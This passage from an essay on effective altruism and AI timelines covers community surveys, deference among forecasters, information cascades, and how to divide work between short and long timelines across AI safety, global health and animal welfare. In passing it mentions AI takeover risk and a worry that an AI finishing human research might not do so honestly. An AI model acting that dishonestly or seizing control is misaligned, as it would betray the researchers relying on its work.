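The 16% is about 49 people, or 12% of everyone surveyed. Most of them also count towards the 22% in the first row, so the two figures can't be added. Some may have objected to longtermism more than to AI, and the survey had no question about timelines. It also took place more than a year before 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI, so the share may be higher now.

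In the same survey, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% said more engaged. Moss and colleagues didn't ask how much the focus on AI had contributed to these changes, and the FTX scandal was still recent. They also warned that people who had largely withdrawn were unlikely to respond.

A larger EA Survey followed in 2024. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports its findings on causes, which rest on about 1,850 respondents. Average satisfaction with the community was 7.11 out of 10, close to the 7.26 recorded in 2020, so there was no sign of a general collapse in morale. People who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be happier with the community, whereas those who gave global health a middling priority were happier than those who put it at the top.

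Respondents who joined before 2010, as Bouchard did, averaged 6.25, compared with 7.55 for those who joined in 2024. This gap would fit a movement that had moved away from its earliest members, but newcomers to any group tend to be enthusiastic, and there are probably few very early members.

The survey gives less support to the idea that people are leaving over AI. About 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and only 5% thought it unlikely. These answers hardly differed between people who highly prioritized AI risk and people who highly prioritized global health.

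Those figures could not include people who had already left. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, suggests how people might leave without being pushed out. In hbesceli's view, people who share the movement's principles but not its usual conclusions seem less "aligned" to others, look like weaker candidates for jobs, feel less at home and gradually drift away. The post blames this partly on the pursuit of growth. When hbesceli managed grants to local groups, a group's funding depended largely on whether its members had found jobs that the Centre considered high-impact, which gave organisers a reason to steer people towards those jobs. These pressures would affect dissenters of every kind, including those who disagree about AI.

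It is also hard to tell when somebody has left the movement. In April 2025 Bouchard wrote that her heart was no longer in effective altruism and that the world might be better off if the movement closed down, but in October 2026 she was still posting on its Forum.

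## Do people in the movement reach their timelines independently?

Many people in the movement probably don't reach their timelines independently. Some have built their own forecasts, but others have picked up theirs from a few well-known forecasters, sometimes without noticing. Agreement within the movement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although this doesn't show whether the dates are too early or too late.

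### The same ten people

By October 2022 it had become fashionable in the movement to ask people for their timelines. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of those who answered had an independent impression, meaning what they would believe from the arguments alone, and that the rest were deferring, meaning they adopted or moved towards the estimate of someone whose judgement they trusted. Since they rarely said so, listeners would treat each answer as new evidence, even if everything the community knew came from the same few people, perhaps ten by Clarke's guess.

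Clarke feared that people would become too confident, and that the community would think it had nearly settled the question because everyone kept hearing the same views. Groups of friends might also converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke proposed that people say whom they defer to and how, and ask others to do the same. Instead of "median 2040", for example, someone might say that they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's model and got 2030, but didn't know whether they accepted its assumptions.

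One commenter encountered this problem in 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted had said so. He asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people's agreement had added almost no evidence beyond his own claim.

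Another commenter pointed out that people can defer without realising it. When somebody gives technical reasons for their AI timeline, the listener may feel persuaded by the reasons while really trusting the speaker. The listener also hears only the arguments the speaker chose to pass on.

### The 2022 survey

In the same post, Clarke advertised a survey open to anyone, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered it that month. Respondents named the sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, and could name themselves. Clarke (2023) reported in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any other source. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices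 changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Some of these people's views rest on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano under Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He put Yudkowsky under MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky helped to found, and Kokotajlo in a separate group. Grouped this way, the five most popular forecasters count as only three sources. Clarke was still surprised by how many different people the respondents named, and by how many respondents said they relied on their own view.

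The survey may understate deference. People like to be seen as having their own view, so those who had one were perhaps keener to respond, and others may have exaggerated their independence. One reader suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. A LessWrong user who thought they might have answered "inside view" later admitted that their view had really been a mix of confusion, doubts about other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced this user even when they thought they were judging for themselves. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones. If a respondent named a friend who follows Cotra, the survey counted the friend as a separate source.

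The results describe a small group of volunteers in the month before ChatGPT came out, and there doesn't seem to be a newer version. The names would probably be different now because the AI Futures Project and METR have since become central to the debate.

The complaint persists in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), where Tsvi, a LessWrong writer who has worked on AI safety, writes that most resources for reducing existential risk are allocated on the presumption that AGI is less than ten years away. Tsvi considers this consensus somewhat overconfident and less real than it seems, and gives a personal example of how such a consensus can form. When people asked in 2016 why Tsvi was studying decision theory, Tsvi explained at length how it would help make AI safe. Tsvi now wishes the answer had been that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and Tsvi knew maths.

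### What a hundred estimates are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have the same correlation *r*. This is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. Their average estimate is then worth as much as the average of this many independent estimates:

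n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an illustrative 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two. Adding another 900 forecasters would hardly raise the result, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which here is two.

If a typical forecaster misses by ten years, the average of 100 independent forecasts would typically miss by one year. With a correlation of 0.5 between the forecasters' errors, the average would typically miss by about seven years. Someone who ignored the correlation would think the average was about seven times as precise as it was.

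The same formula applies to Clarke's worry. If a hundred people consist of ten forecasters and nine people who copy each one exactly, their estimates are worth ten independent ones. But the ten forecasters also read one another's work, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the hundred estimates are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors are, and the correlation will be hard to measure until AGI arrives and the forecasts can be checked. Errors can be correlated because forecasters copy each other, but also because they rely on the same evidence. When the AI Futures Project's forecasters all shortened their timelines in November 2026, they were responding to a single METR estimate about Anthropic. If that estimate was wrong, they could have been wrong together, even if each had done the calculations alone.

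People often fail to correct for this kind of overlap. In the experiments in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), many participants treated repeated information as new, and their beliefs swung too far as a result. Effective altruists discuss the problem more than most people do, but they may still make the same mistake.

### Does the movement favour early dates?

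Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, makes the fullest case that the movement's social life pushes people towards alarming views. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, still considers the risk from AI important. He mainly disputes very high estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but much of his argument also applies to short timelines.

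His first concern is that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for worrying about AGI, while no community has put the same effort into the case against. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else, so the best objections may never get written. Another member of Samotsvety compared this with Christianity, which has far more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so the arguments for it can look stronger than they are. The same member acknowledged that true beliefs can have many defenders too, as evolution does against creationism.

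*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) gives some reason to think this matters. In its experiments, some people fully corrected for evidence that the selection process had hidden from them, but many formed their beliefs as if that evidence didn't exist. One reader of the February 2026 Summit survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, complained that the organisers had invited a like-minded group, recommended memos by its leading figures, and then polled it. The organiser thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The disputed memos were about people using AI to seize power, so they are more likely to have influenced attendees' priorities than their timelines.

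Sempere also worries about social rewards. He noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspects that the movement's leaders there treat short timelines as a sign of being rational, which would give newcomers a strong incentive to be persuaded. He also helped at a rationality camp that separated young people from their normal lives, and he thinks this kind of separation makes people more open to strange ideas, whether or not they are true.

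A critic replied that people in the movement look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that the subject is old enough for both sides to have found most of the important arguments, so people can now assess them directly. The critic also thought the wider culture put more pressure on people to dismiss AI risk than the movement put on them to accept it. This is a reasonable answer about the arguments themselves, but a newcomer in the Bay Area may still care much more about their colleagues' opinions than the wider culture's.

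Geoffrey Miller, replying to Clarke, described a further bias that he called "anti-deference". If a well-known sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says today's methods can't lead to AGI, people in AI safety may become even more confident that AGI is coming soon. Miller also thought AI safety people ignored whole fields that might be useful, such as cognitive science and the history of technology.

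In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their timelines later, and they remained among the best-known forecasters in the field. They would have had little reason to make that change if the movement gave social rewards only for short timelines.

### Kokotajlo's opposite complaint

Kokotajlo agrees that people copy one another, but has argued that copying made their timelines too long. He said this in an online exchange when Cotra's report put the median for transformative AI in the 2050s. He had called timelines of more than 20 years "long", which made his critic worry that he was presenting his own view as a consensus and encouraging people to copy it.

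Kokotajlo offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. He had asked readers of one of his posts for their independent impressions and for what they believed after considering everything, including other people's views. Timelines were notably shorter in the independent impressions, which suggests that deference had moved people towards later dates. He had also noticed that people with timelines under 15 years often kept quiet about them, or were vague about their reasons for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. He added that short timelines carry more stigma because the general public considers them crazier.

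The poll measures the effect of deference more directly than anything Sempere cites, but people who read Kokotajlo's posts and answer his polls may not be typical. The silence he described has also become less important. The head of Anthropic has publicly predicted AGI within two years, and the people in the movement who complain of hostility are now those with long timelines.

Later events favor Kokotajlo's side for the period he was describing. Cotra was the outside source people named most in 2022, and in 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated AI again. Anyone who copied her 2022 dates probably ended up with timelines she would now consider too long. That doesn't prove that deference caused the long timelines, since they may have been a sensible reading of the evidence at the time.

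### Why a cascade has no direction

In an information cascade, people copy one another's views and then count the copies as separate evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of the research, explains that a cascade begins when what people learn from watching others outweighs their own information. From then on, their own information no longer reaches the group, so the group often gets the answer wrong.

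Suppose people take turns saying whether AGI will come early or late. Both answers are equally likely at first, and each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. The first two people say "early". A third person whose clue points to "late" should still say "early", because two clues outweigh one, and so should everyone after that, whatever their own clue. By the time the hundredth person speaks, 99 people have said "early", but the group has learned only the first two people's clues, which make "early" 80% likely. If the hundredth person counted all 99 answers as independent, they would be almost certain.

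Learning about the cascade should lower that person's confidence from near-certainty to 80%, but it shouldn't make them switch to "late", which is still only 20% likely. If the first two clues had pointed the other way, the same process would have produced an equally confident consensus on "late". Someone whose forecast is spread over many years should likewise widen their 80% interval in both directions without moving the median. The people who repeated Hassabis's prediction in 2018 were repeating something true, even though they had little evidence of their own.

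Selection and social pressure can push timelines in one direction. The selection of who joins AI safety probably makes the field's forecasts earlier than those of informed people in general. If people who expect AGI very soon keep quiet, published forecasts will be later than what people in the field believe. Both can happen at once, and the available evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger. Even correcting perfectly for both would only show what informed people think, and they could be wrong too, as superforecasters were about recent AI progress.

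### Choosing whom to trust

Nobody has time to investigate everything, so most people have to defer to someone. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) warned against relying too heavily on Yudkowsky, who had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

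As Garfinkel recounts, Yudkowsky predicted in 1999, when he was about 20, that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that could rewrite itself. Progress has instead depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel was especially concerned about new members, who may defer to the most famous person because they don't know how much other experts disagree.

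Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked these examples, and he later conceded that they didn't do enough to support his main claim. His leading critic replied that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that quieter people have fewer mistakes only because they made fewer large claims. The critic thought deference was most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for settling exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that being innovative and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. By 2022 the movement already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%. Garfinkel's answer is convincing for timelines, where people mostly copy a date or a probability.

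The critic also found a problem with choosing forecasters by their records. People who report their own impressions will make more visible mistakes than people who first adjust their forecasts towards everyone else's. If the movement trusts the second group more, it ends up deferring to people who are already deferring to others.

*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, was written by someone who had half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose which forecaster to believe. The author had assumed they couldn't improve on people who were smarter and had spent thousands more hours on the question. They came to think this was a mistake, partly because there is no neutral way to defer. To choose between superforecasters and the heads of AI companies, you have to decide whether a good record matters more than inside information, and you need to know something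 about the subject to decide that well.

The essay recommends "mindful" deference, in which you learn why your chosen experts believe what they do. Otherwise you can't tell how new evidence should change the number you copied. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 LessWrong post, makes the same point. The essay doesn't ask everyone to work out timelines from scratch, which it argues would often give worse results. But forecasting surveys and prediction markets need some participants who think for themselves. Someone who copies a good forecaster may get a more accurate date than they could have produced alone, but they give the group no new information.

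How much independent thinking we should expect from people depends on their role. Wei Dai disagreed with Tsvi, arguing that people planning careers in AI safety could have studied Yudkowsky's strategy and judged it for themselves. Wei Dai himself had noticed what he considered obvious mistakes in it at the time. Tsvi replied that each of the main questions could take a whole career, so even specialists have to defer on some of them. Wei Dai's standard is reasonable for people who publish forecasts or decide where large sums go, but too demanding for a student choosing a degree.

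Both the student and the specialist can still say where their date came from. If someone says they expect AGI soon mainly because Kokotajlo does, a person who disagrees can examine Kokotajlo's reasons and check whether he still believes it.

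## Should the movement aim its work at short or long timelines?

Effective altruists don't know when AI will transform the world, so they have to divide their work between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival. Toby Ord and his leading critic on the EA Forum both think early arrival should get more work than its probability alone would justify, but they disagree about how much more. The answer depends mainly on how much good the work would do in each case, which is even harder to estimate than the date.

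### The decision as a sum

The simple calculation from earlier, V × (1 − p), reduces a project's value by the chance that AI overturns its plans before it pays off. It treats all the cases in which the project finishes as equally valuable. But the same work might make more difference if AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045. The difference that a unit of work makes if AI arrives at a given time is its leverage. A fuller calculation multiplies three numbers for each possible arrival time and adds up the results:

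value = sum over all arrival times of (probability of that time × chance that the project pays off first × leverage)

Suppose two projects would do equal good under the same conditions, but one takes effect at once and the other in five years. Let p be the chance that AI arrives within five years, and let L be the leverage of work if it does, where leverage is 1 if AI arrives later. The quick project is worth p × L + (1 − p). The slow one is worth only 1 − p, because it takes effect too late if AI arrives within five years. The table shows how many times better the slow project must be to make up for the delay.

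| | 20% chance of AI within five years | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Work has the same leverage whenever AI comes | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| Work has three times the leverage if AI comes early | 1.75 times | 4 times |

The threefold figure for leverage is only an illustration, but leverage matters about as much as the forecast, so two people who agree on the date can still disagree about whether to start a slow project.

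### Ord's case for slower projects

Ord's *Broad Timelines* puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare much more for an early arrival. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the plausible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual.

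He has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI. He suspects they have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it, though he admits he can't see everything they do. In a later Forum exchange he added that even if its median estimate is right, the movement does too little for the half of cases in which AI comes later.

If AI arrives in 2028, the president and the leading companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections. A burst bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies. China will have had 13 years under American chip export limits to build its own chip industry, and it may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may accept regulation that nobody would propose now. People who warned about AI may also have lost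 credibility after so many years without the changes they described.

Ord concludes that people planning for 2035 should be open to ideas that wouldn't work today and put less effort into plans that depend on who currently runs the government or the AI companies. They should also be slower to compromise their values to please those leaders, and spend less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

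If AGI arrives later, there is also time for projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation, training students or rising through a government department. One of Ord's examples is AI governance. Allan Dafoe was trying to establish it as a field when he and Ord met ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets many people who work on those threats because they read it.

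These are successes chosen with hindsight, and they began when most people expected longer timelines. They show that slow projects can have enormous benefits, but not how often they do.

### The book example

Ord estimates that a new book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and reach readers. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After *The Precipice*, he assumed there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

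Ord's leading critic in the comments expects AI sooner, with a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. On those figures the book keeps about half its value. The two forecasts use different thresholds, since AI could automate AI research some time before it transforms everything else, and a book might still do some good in between. Even if we ignore that difference, the book is only 1.6 times as valuable on Ord's forecast as on the critic's.

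A person's options often differ by more than that. Ord notes that the best is often several times better than the second best, and he guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. If leverage is equal, someone whose book would do five times as much good as their next-best idea should write it on either forecast. If it would do only one and a half times as much good, they should write it on Ord's forecast but not on the critic's.

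Ord published his figures in March 2026. By November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave expert-level AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Anyone who accepts those numbers should expect a five-year project started now to keep at most 35% to 65% of its value, and less once they include the chance of AI arriving from 2028 onwards. This makes slow projects harder to justify but doesn't rule out exceptional ones.

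### The case for planning around early arrival

The critic agrees with Ord that forecasts should be broad, but thinks most people, or at least most of the best people, should still focus on short timelines. One reason is that fewer people are working on AI safety now than will be later. Ord accepts this point, and says that for some direct work it matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The critic also thinks AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early, so there is more risk to remove, and that an early arrival is easier to plan for because less will have changed. The critic's last reason is that people tend to think more clearly about things that seem close.

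Work achieves most when the outcome is in doubt, so greater danger raises leverage only up to a point. Suppose a piece of work doubles the odds of a good outcome. A 50% chance would rise to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points, but a 95% chance would rise only to about 97%, and a 1% chance only to about 2%.

Tsvi, the LessWrong writer who doubts the consensus on short timelines, thinks the situation is close to hopeless if AGI arrives early. He expects nobody to solve alignment, the problem of making AGI pursue the aims its makers intend, within five years, and thinks everyone would die if AGI arrived by then. He wants some people to pursue ideas that would help only if AGI takes 20 or 50 years. The critic also thinks early arrival is very dangerous, but the two draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether anything can be done in time.

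The critic's last argument is that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes later, while slow work is less useful if AI comes early. Developing a safety technique for today's models also trains researchers, who can then move on to other problems. One LessWrong reader doubted that such work does so little harm if timelines are long. The reader wrote that AI companies such as Anthropic argue that powerful AI may come soon and that careful people should therefore be at the forefront, and then push the technology forward. If AI was decades away, people acting on this argument may have shortened the wait. The objection applies to building AI or funding the companies that build it, but much less to testing it for dangerous behaviour.

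Slow research may also keep more of its value than the sum suggests. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI systems could take over unfinished research from people. People could then ask the AI to continue a half-developed research programme, rather than rely entirely on its judgement about what to study. This helps only if the AI is capable enough to finish the work and trustworthy enough to do it honestly, and alignment researchers are worried about the second condition.

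Another commenter on Ord's essay doubted that people working on AI were hedging well against its early arrival. Many of them study problems other than alignment on the assumption that AI will come late, and the commenter had seen almost no research on how to solve those problems if it came early. The best answer the commenter knew was to pause AI development. A shorter timeline makes researchers less likely to solve alignment before AI arrives, which strengthens the case for trying to gain time instead. Ord's suspicion rests partly on how often people call for work aimed at short timelines, but the commenter's question of whether current work would finish in time is a better test of a hedge.

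### Is work really worth more if AI comes early?

The most detailed challenge to the critic's view is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. It compares cases in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill and Taylor agree that an AI takeover is probably more likely in the earliest case, but they also ask how good the future would be without one, because cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth more if that future is better.

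To compare those futures, each of them guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the EA Forum version of the note, gives their figures in a table. All the probabilities assume that AI hasn't taken over, and each row assumes that the rows above it have gone well.

| Chance that (Taylor's guess / MacAskill's guess) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
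|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes most of the world's power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No war, pandemic or similar catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and combine their views well | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Everything goes well | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 14% / 4.3% |

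By both Taylor's and MacAskill's guesses, the future goes best if AI research is automated in 2035. Its value is 29% higher than if automation came in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 54% higher on MacAskill's. If automation came in 2027, AI would probably improve very fast, which would make it easier for a few people to seize control. By 2045, China would be more likely to lead in AI, and both Taylor and MacAskill expect worse results if an authoritarian government leads. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 16%, not the published 14%, but this doesn't change the ranking of the dates.

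I would put little weight on any one of these numbers. Taylor calls some of hers "illegible guesses", and her estimate of how likely things are to go well in 2027 differs about fivefold from her co-author's. They agree on the order of the dates, but they wrote the note together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate estimates would be.

The method is still useful because it gives people a break-even point. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately often meet this threshold. They doubt that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and they suggest that funders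 plan for dates closer to 2035.

Waiting also lets the movement grow. Forethought puts the movement's past growth at 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by about two to six. But governments and other donors could also start work in those eight years, so each extra dollar might achieve less. Effective altruists also have unusually close ties to today's leading AI companies, and would probably lose much of the influence those ties give them if governments or Chinese companies took over.

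For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for 2045. Such work matters only if AI doesn't take over, which seems more likely if the world has had longer to prepare. The critic called this the strongest argument for long timelines but didn't accept it.

The value of some strategies depends on when advanced AI arrives. Teaching school pupils about AI safety, or helping a candidate win state office in the hope that they later reach national office, will do little by 2027. Building up AI safety research in China takes years and matters more if China may eventually lead in AI. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if advanced AI comes soon.

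### Doctorates and other slow careers

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, applied this calculation to the choice of whether to do a PhD. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9% chance that the question's conditions had already been met. Excluding that 9%, if work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of a career's value. The delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a bit more than twice as effective.

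Lawsen didn't trust the forecast to be that precise, and he thought the calculation undervalued doctorates. Doctoral students do research, some of it important, and some careers require the degree. A person's fit with a particular doctorate can easily matter more than a factor of two. He did see drawbacks to doctorates if AI comes soon. Researchers at companies have better access to the most advanced models, and someone who could do the job without a doctorate should find that out before starting one.

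One commenter thought Lawsen had understated the urgency by treating a year of work before AGI as equally valuable whenever it is done. A person who joins a growing field early can help it grow. If the field is still growing at 10% to 20% a year when the danger arrives, each year's head start makes that work 10% to 20% more valuable. Over ten years this compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2, though the commenter gave a range of 3 to 10. Research also has to happen in order, so a hundred people working for one year can't replace ten people working for ten.

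Lawsen replied that a doctorate takes the place of a person's least experienced years of work, not their average ones. Experienced researchers may become more useful as a field grows, because newcomers need guidance. People who work just before AGI will also have a much better idea of what it looks like. Leaving a doctorate if timelines shorten is also easier than suddenly starting one if they lengthen.

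Fit matters more than small changes in a forecast, but his title overstates the point. Being twice as effective is a high standard for a student whose alternative is a good research job, and the forecasts of November 2026 would raise it further. Timelines matter little for someone who is badly suited to a doctorate or exceptionally well suited to one, but they could easily decide the choice for everyone in between.

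### Global health

Programmes against poverty and disease vary widely in how quickly they help. If the chance of transformative AI were the same every year, Ord's median of 2038 would imply a yearly chance of about 5.6%. If AI also ended each programme's effects when it arrived, bed nets, which last about three years, would on average lose about 8% of their protection. A rise in wages spread evenly over the next 40 years would lose about 60% of its benefit. This simplified calculation shows why Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, recommended moving some money towards programmes that work fast.

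OscarD (2022) pointed out in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* that GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year, of which only 1.4 percentage points covered the chance that some major event would change the world. That implies about a 13% chance of such an event over ten years. He argued that this was much lower than the timelines of many AI safety researchers implied, and that GiveWell should either raise the figure or explain why it disagreed.

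A higher rate is right only if AI makes the benefits disappear. A child saved from malaria can expect decades of life. An AI catastrophe would cut that life short, but a good outcome might make it longer and richer. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the argument that today's programmes hardly matter because AI will solve poverty anyway. AI could speed up the search for vaccines and help farmers breed crops that survive heat, but clinics would still need staff and supplies. AI could also help repressive governments watch their citizens, and automation could prevent poor countries from growing rich through low-wage manufacturing, as other countries did. Rethink Priorities therefore still considers traditional health programmes an important way to help.

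*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, a 2025 essay by Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author, argues against abandoning causes other than AI. If AI might solve poverty, it might also solve AI safety, so that possibility doesn't favour working on one over the other. Work on other causes keeps its value in every case where AI doesn't kill everyone. Pausing this work until the world settles down would let skills and organisations decay.

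AI can even make some of this work more valuable. Controls on the ingredients of biological weapons do limited good while few people know how to build the weapons, but they matter much more if anyone can learn how from AI.

Several readers replied that Clatterbuck and her co-author had answered the wrong question, because a malaria programme might keep nearly all its value and still do less good than work on AI. Both writers accepted the distinction and said they had deliberately left that comparison aside. Their essay is a good answer to someone who thinks malaria work has become pointless, but a donor can't use it to choose between the two causes.

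### Animal welfare

Many animal welfare campaigns take years to help any animals. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and West, 2025) recommends reducing the value of such work by about 10% for each year it takes. One charity's analysis had assumed that companies' promises to improve conditions would stay relevant for a median of 37 years, and allowing for AI in this way cut the figure to 9. For example, a promise by McDonald's to buy cage-free eggs may mean nothing in an economy where McDonald's no longer exists. Lizka and West would therefore count almost no benefits after AI transforms the world, unless someone can explain why a particular change would last.

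After about two days of research, they still concluded that the field shouldn't change radically yet. They were interested in using AI to make ordinary campaigns more effective and in stopping governments from passing laws that might preserve factory farming after it had lost its economic purpose. They were less sure about teaching AI systems to care about animals, because later systems may not inherit those values.

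*What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines* (Hazo, 2025) compares how quickly different kinds of work help animals. A machine that stuns shrimp before slaughter helps as soon as a producer installs it. Persuading people to eat less beef takes longer to have an effect, because American cattle live for 18 to 22 months before slaughter and farmers have already bred the next year and a half's supply. Replacing caged housing can take years. If timelines are short, meat grown from cells is unlikely to replace much farming before AI arrives.

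Someone who works on corporate campaigns replied that some of these changes are faster than Hazo thought. For example, farmers have already built up stocks of slower-growing chickens, so expanding them now takes a year or two. The campaigner also pointed out that breed affects a chicken's welfare far more than the method of slaughter does, so the fastest improvement may not be the best one.

In the comments, West gave an example of how the date farming ends can change which of two programmes spares more animals. One spares four animals a year for as long as farming lasts, and the other spares five a year for only ten years. If farming ends in 20 years, the first spares 80 animals and the second 50. If it ends in ten, the first spares 40 and the second 50.

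Some funders think their colleagues have hardly begun to make such comparisons. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), a funder of alternatives to meat, compares the situation with 2023 and 2024, when global health and climate donors knew that Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning the election but mostly didn't plan for it. His administration then dismantled USAID, the American aid agency. A reader found it strange that someone could shorten their timelines so much without asking whether to fund AI work instead. Hazo answers that animal advocates could openly treat their movement as a bet on longer timelines.

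### One person's choice and the whole portfolio

Unlike most individuals, a movement can spread its work over many projects, and it has good reason to, because the first few people working on a problem usually achieve more than the last few. Suppose each doubling of the work aimed at a given arrival date adds the same amount of good, apart from differences in leverage. The best share of the work for each date is then proportional to the date's probability times its leverage.

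The commenter who answered Lawsen suggested that if short (under ten years), medium and long timelines were each 33% likely, the community might do best to split its work about 70%, 15% and 15% among them. Under the rule above, that split implies that work has almost five times as much leverage if timelines are short. With three times the leverage, the split would be 60%, 20% and 20%. In both cases, at least 30% of the work is still aimed at medium and long timelines.

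Tsvi describes how a movement can split its money wrongly between short and long timelines even if everyone has the right forecast. A hundred funders might agree that 60% of the money should go to projects that help if AI comes early. But if each funder backs the best project on the same list, and those projects are at the top, they get all the money. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders conclude that there are no good ones. Each funder therefore needs to consider what the others are already funding as well as which project looks best.

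In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety researchers took a different approach to the uncertainty, which they called "anytime" safety. It means concentrating on protections that the company could quickly add to its existing training methods, so that some are ready whenever the danger comes. This removes much of the risk of finishing too late. But protections designed for today's training methods may not suit the AI that companies are building in 2035, so the approach can't replace slower research.

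Individuals can contribute to a balanced portfolio without dividing their own work in the same proportions. An experienced researcher who could start on a safety problem tomorrow has a strong reason to plan for early arrival. A first-year student can do little about AI that arrives in 2028 and may do far more good by preparing for the 2030s, even if they think early arrival is more likely. One young LessWrong reader found Ord's essay heartening for this reason.

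One reader of Lawsen's essay wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should do doctorates. The reader thought shorter timelines had probably lowered that number, so a student would now need to be better suited to a doctorate to justify starting one. Lawsen answered that centrally planning how many people take each path is usually not a sensible way to allocate talent. Even a rough target would be of little use without knowing how many people are already on each path, and nobody appears to have counted. It is therefore hard to confirm or reject Ord's suspicion that the movement has bet too heavily on AI arriving early.

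## How should timelines be discussed, inside the movement and in public?

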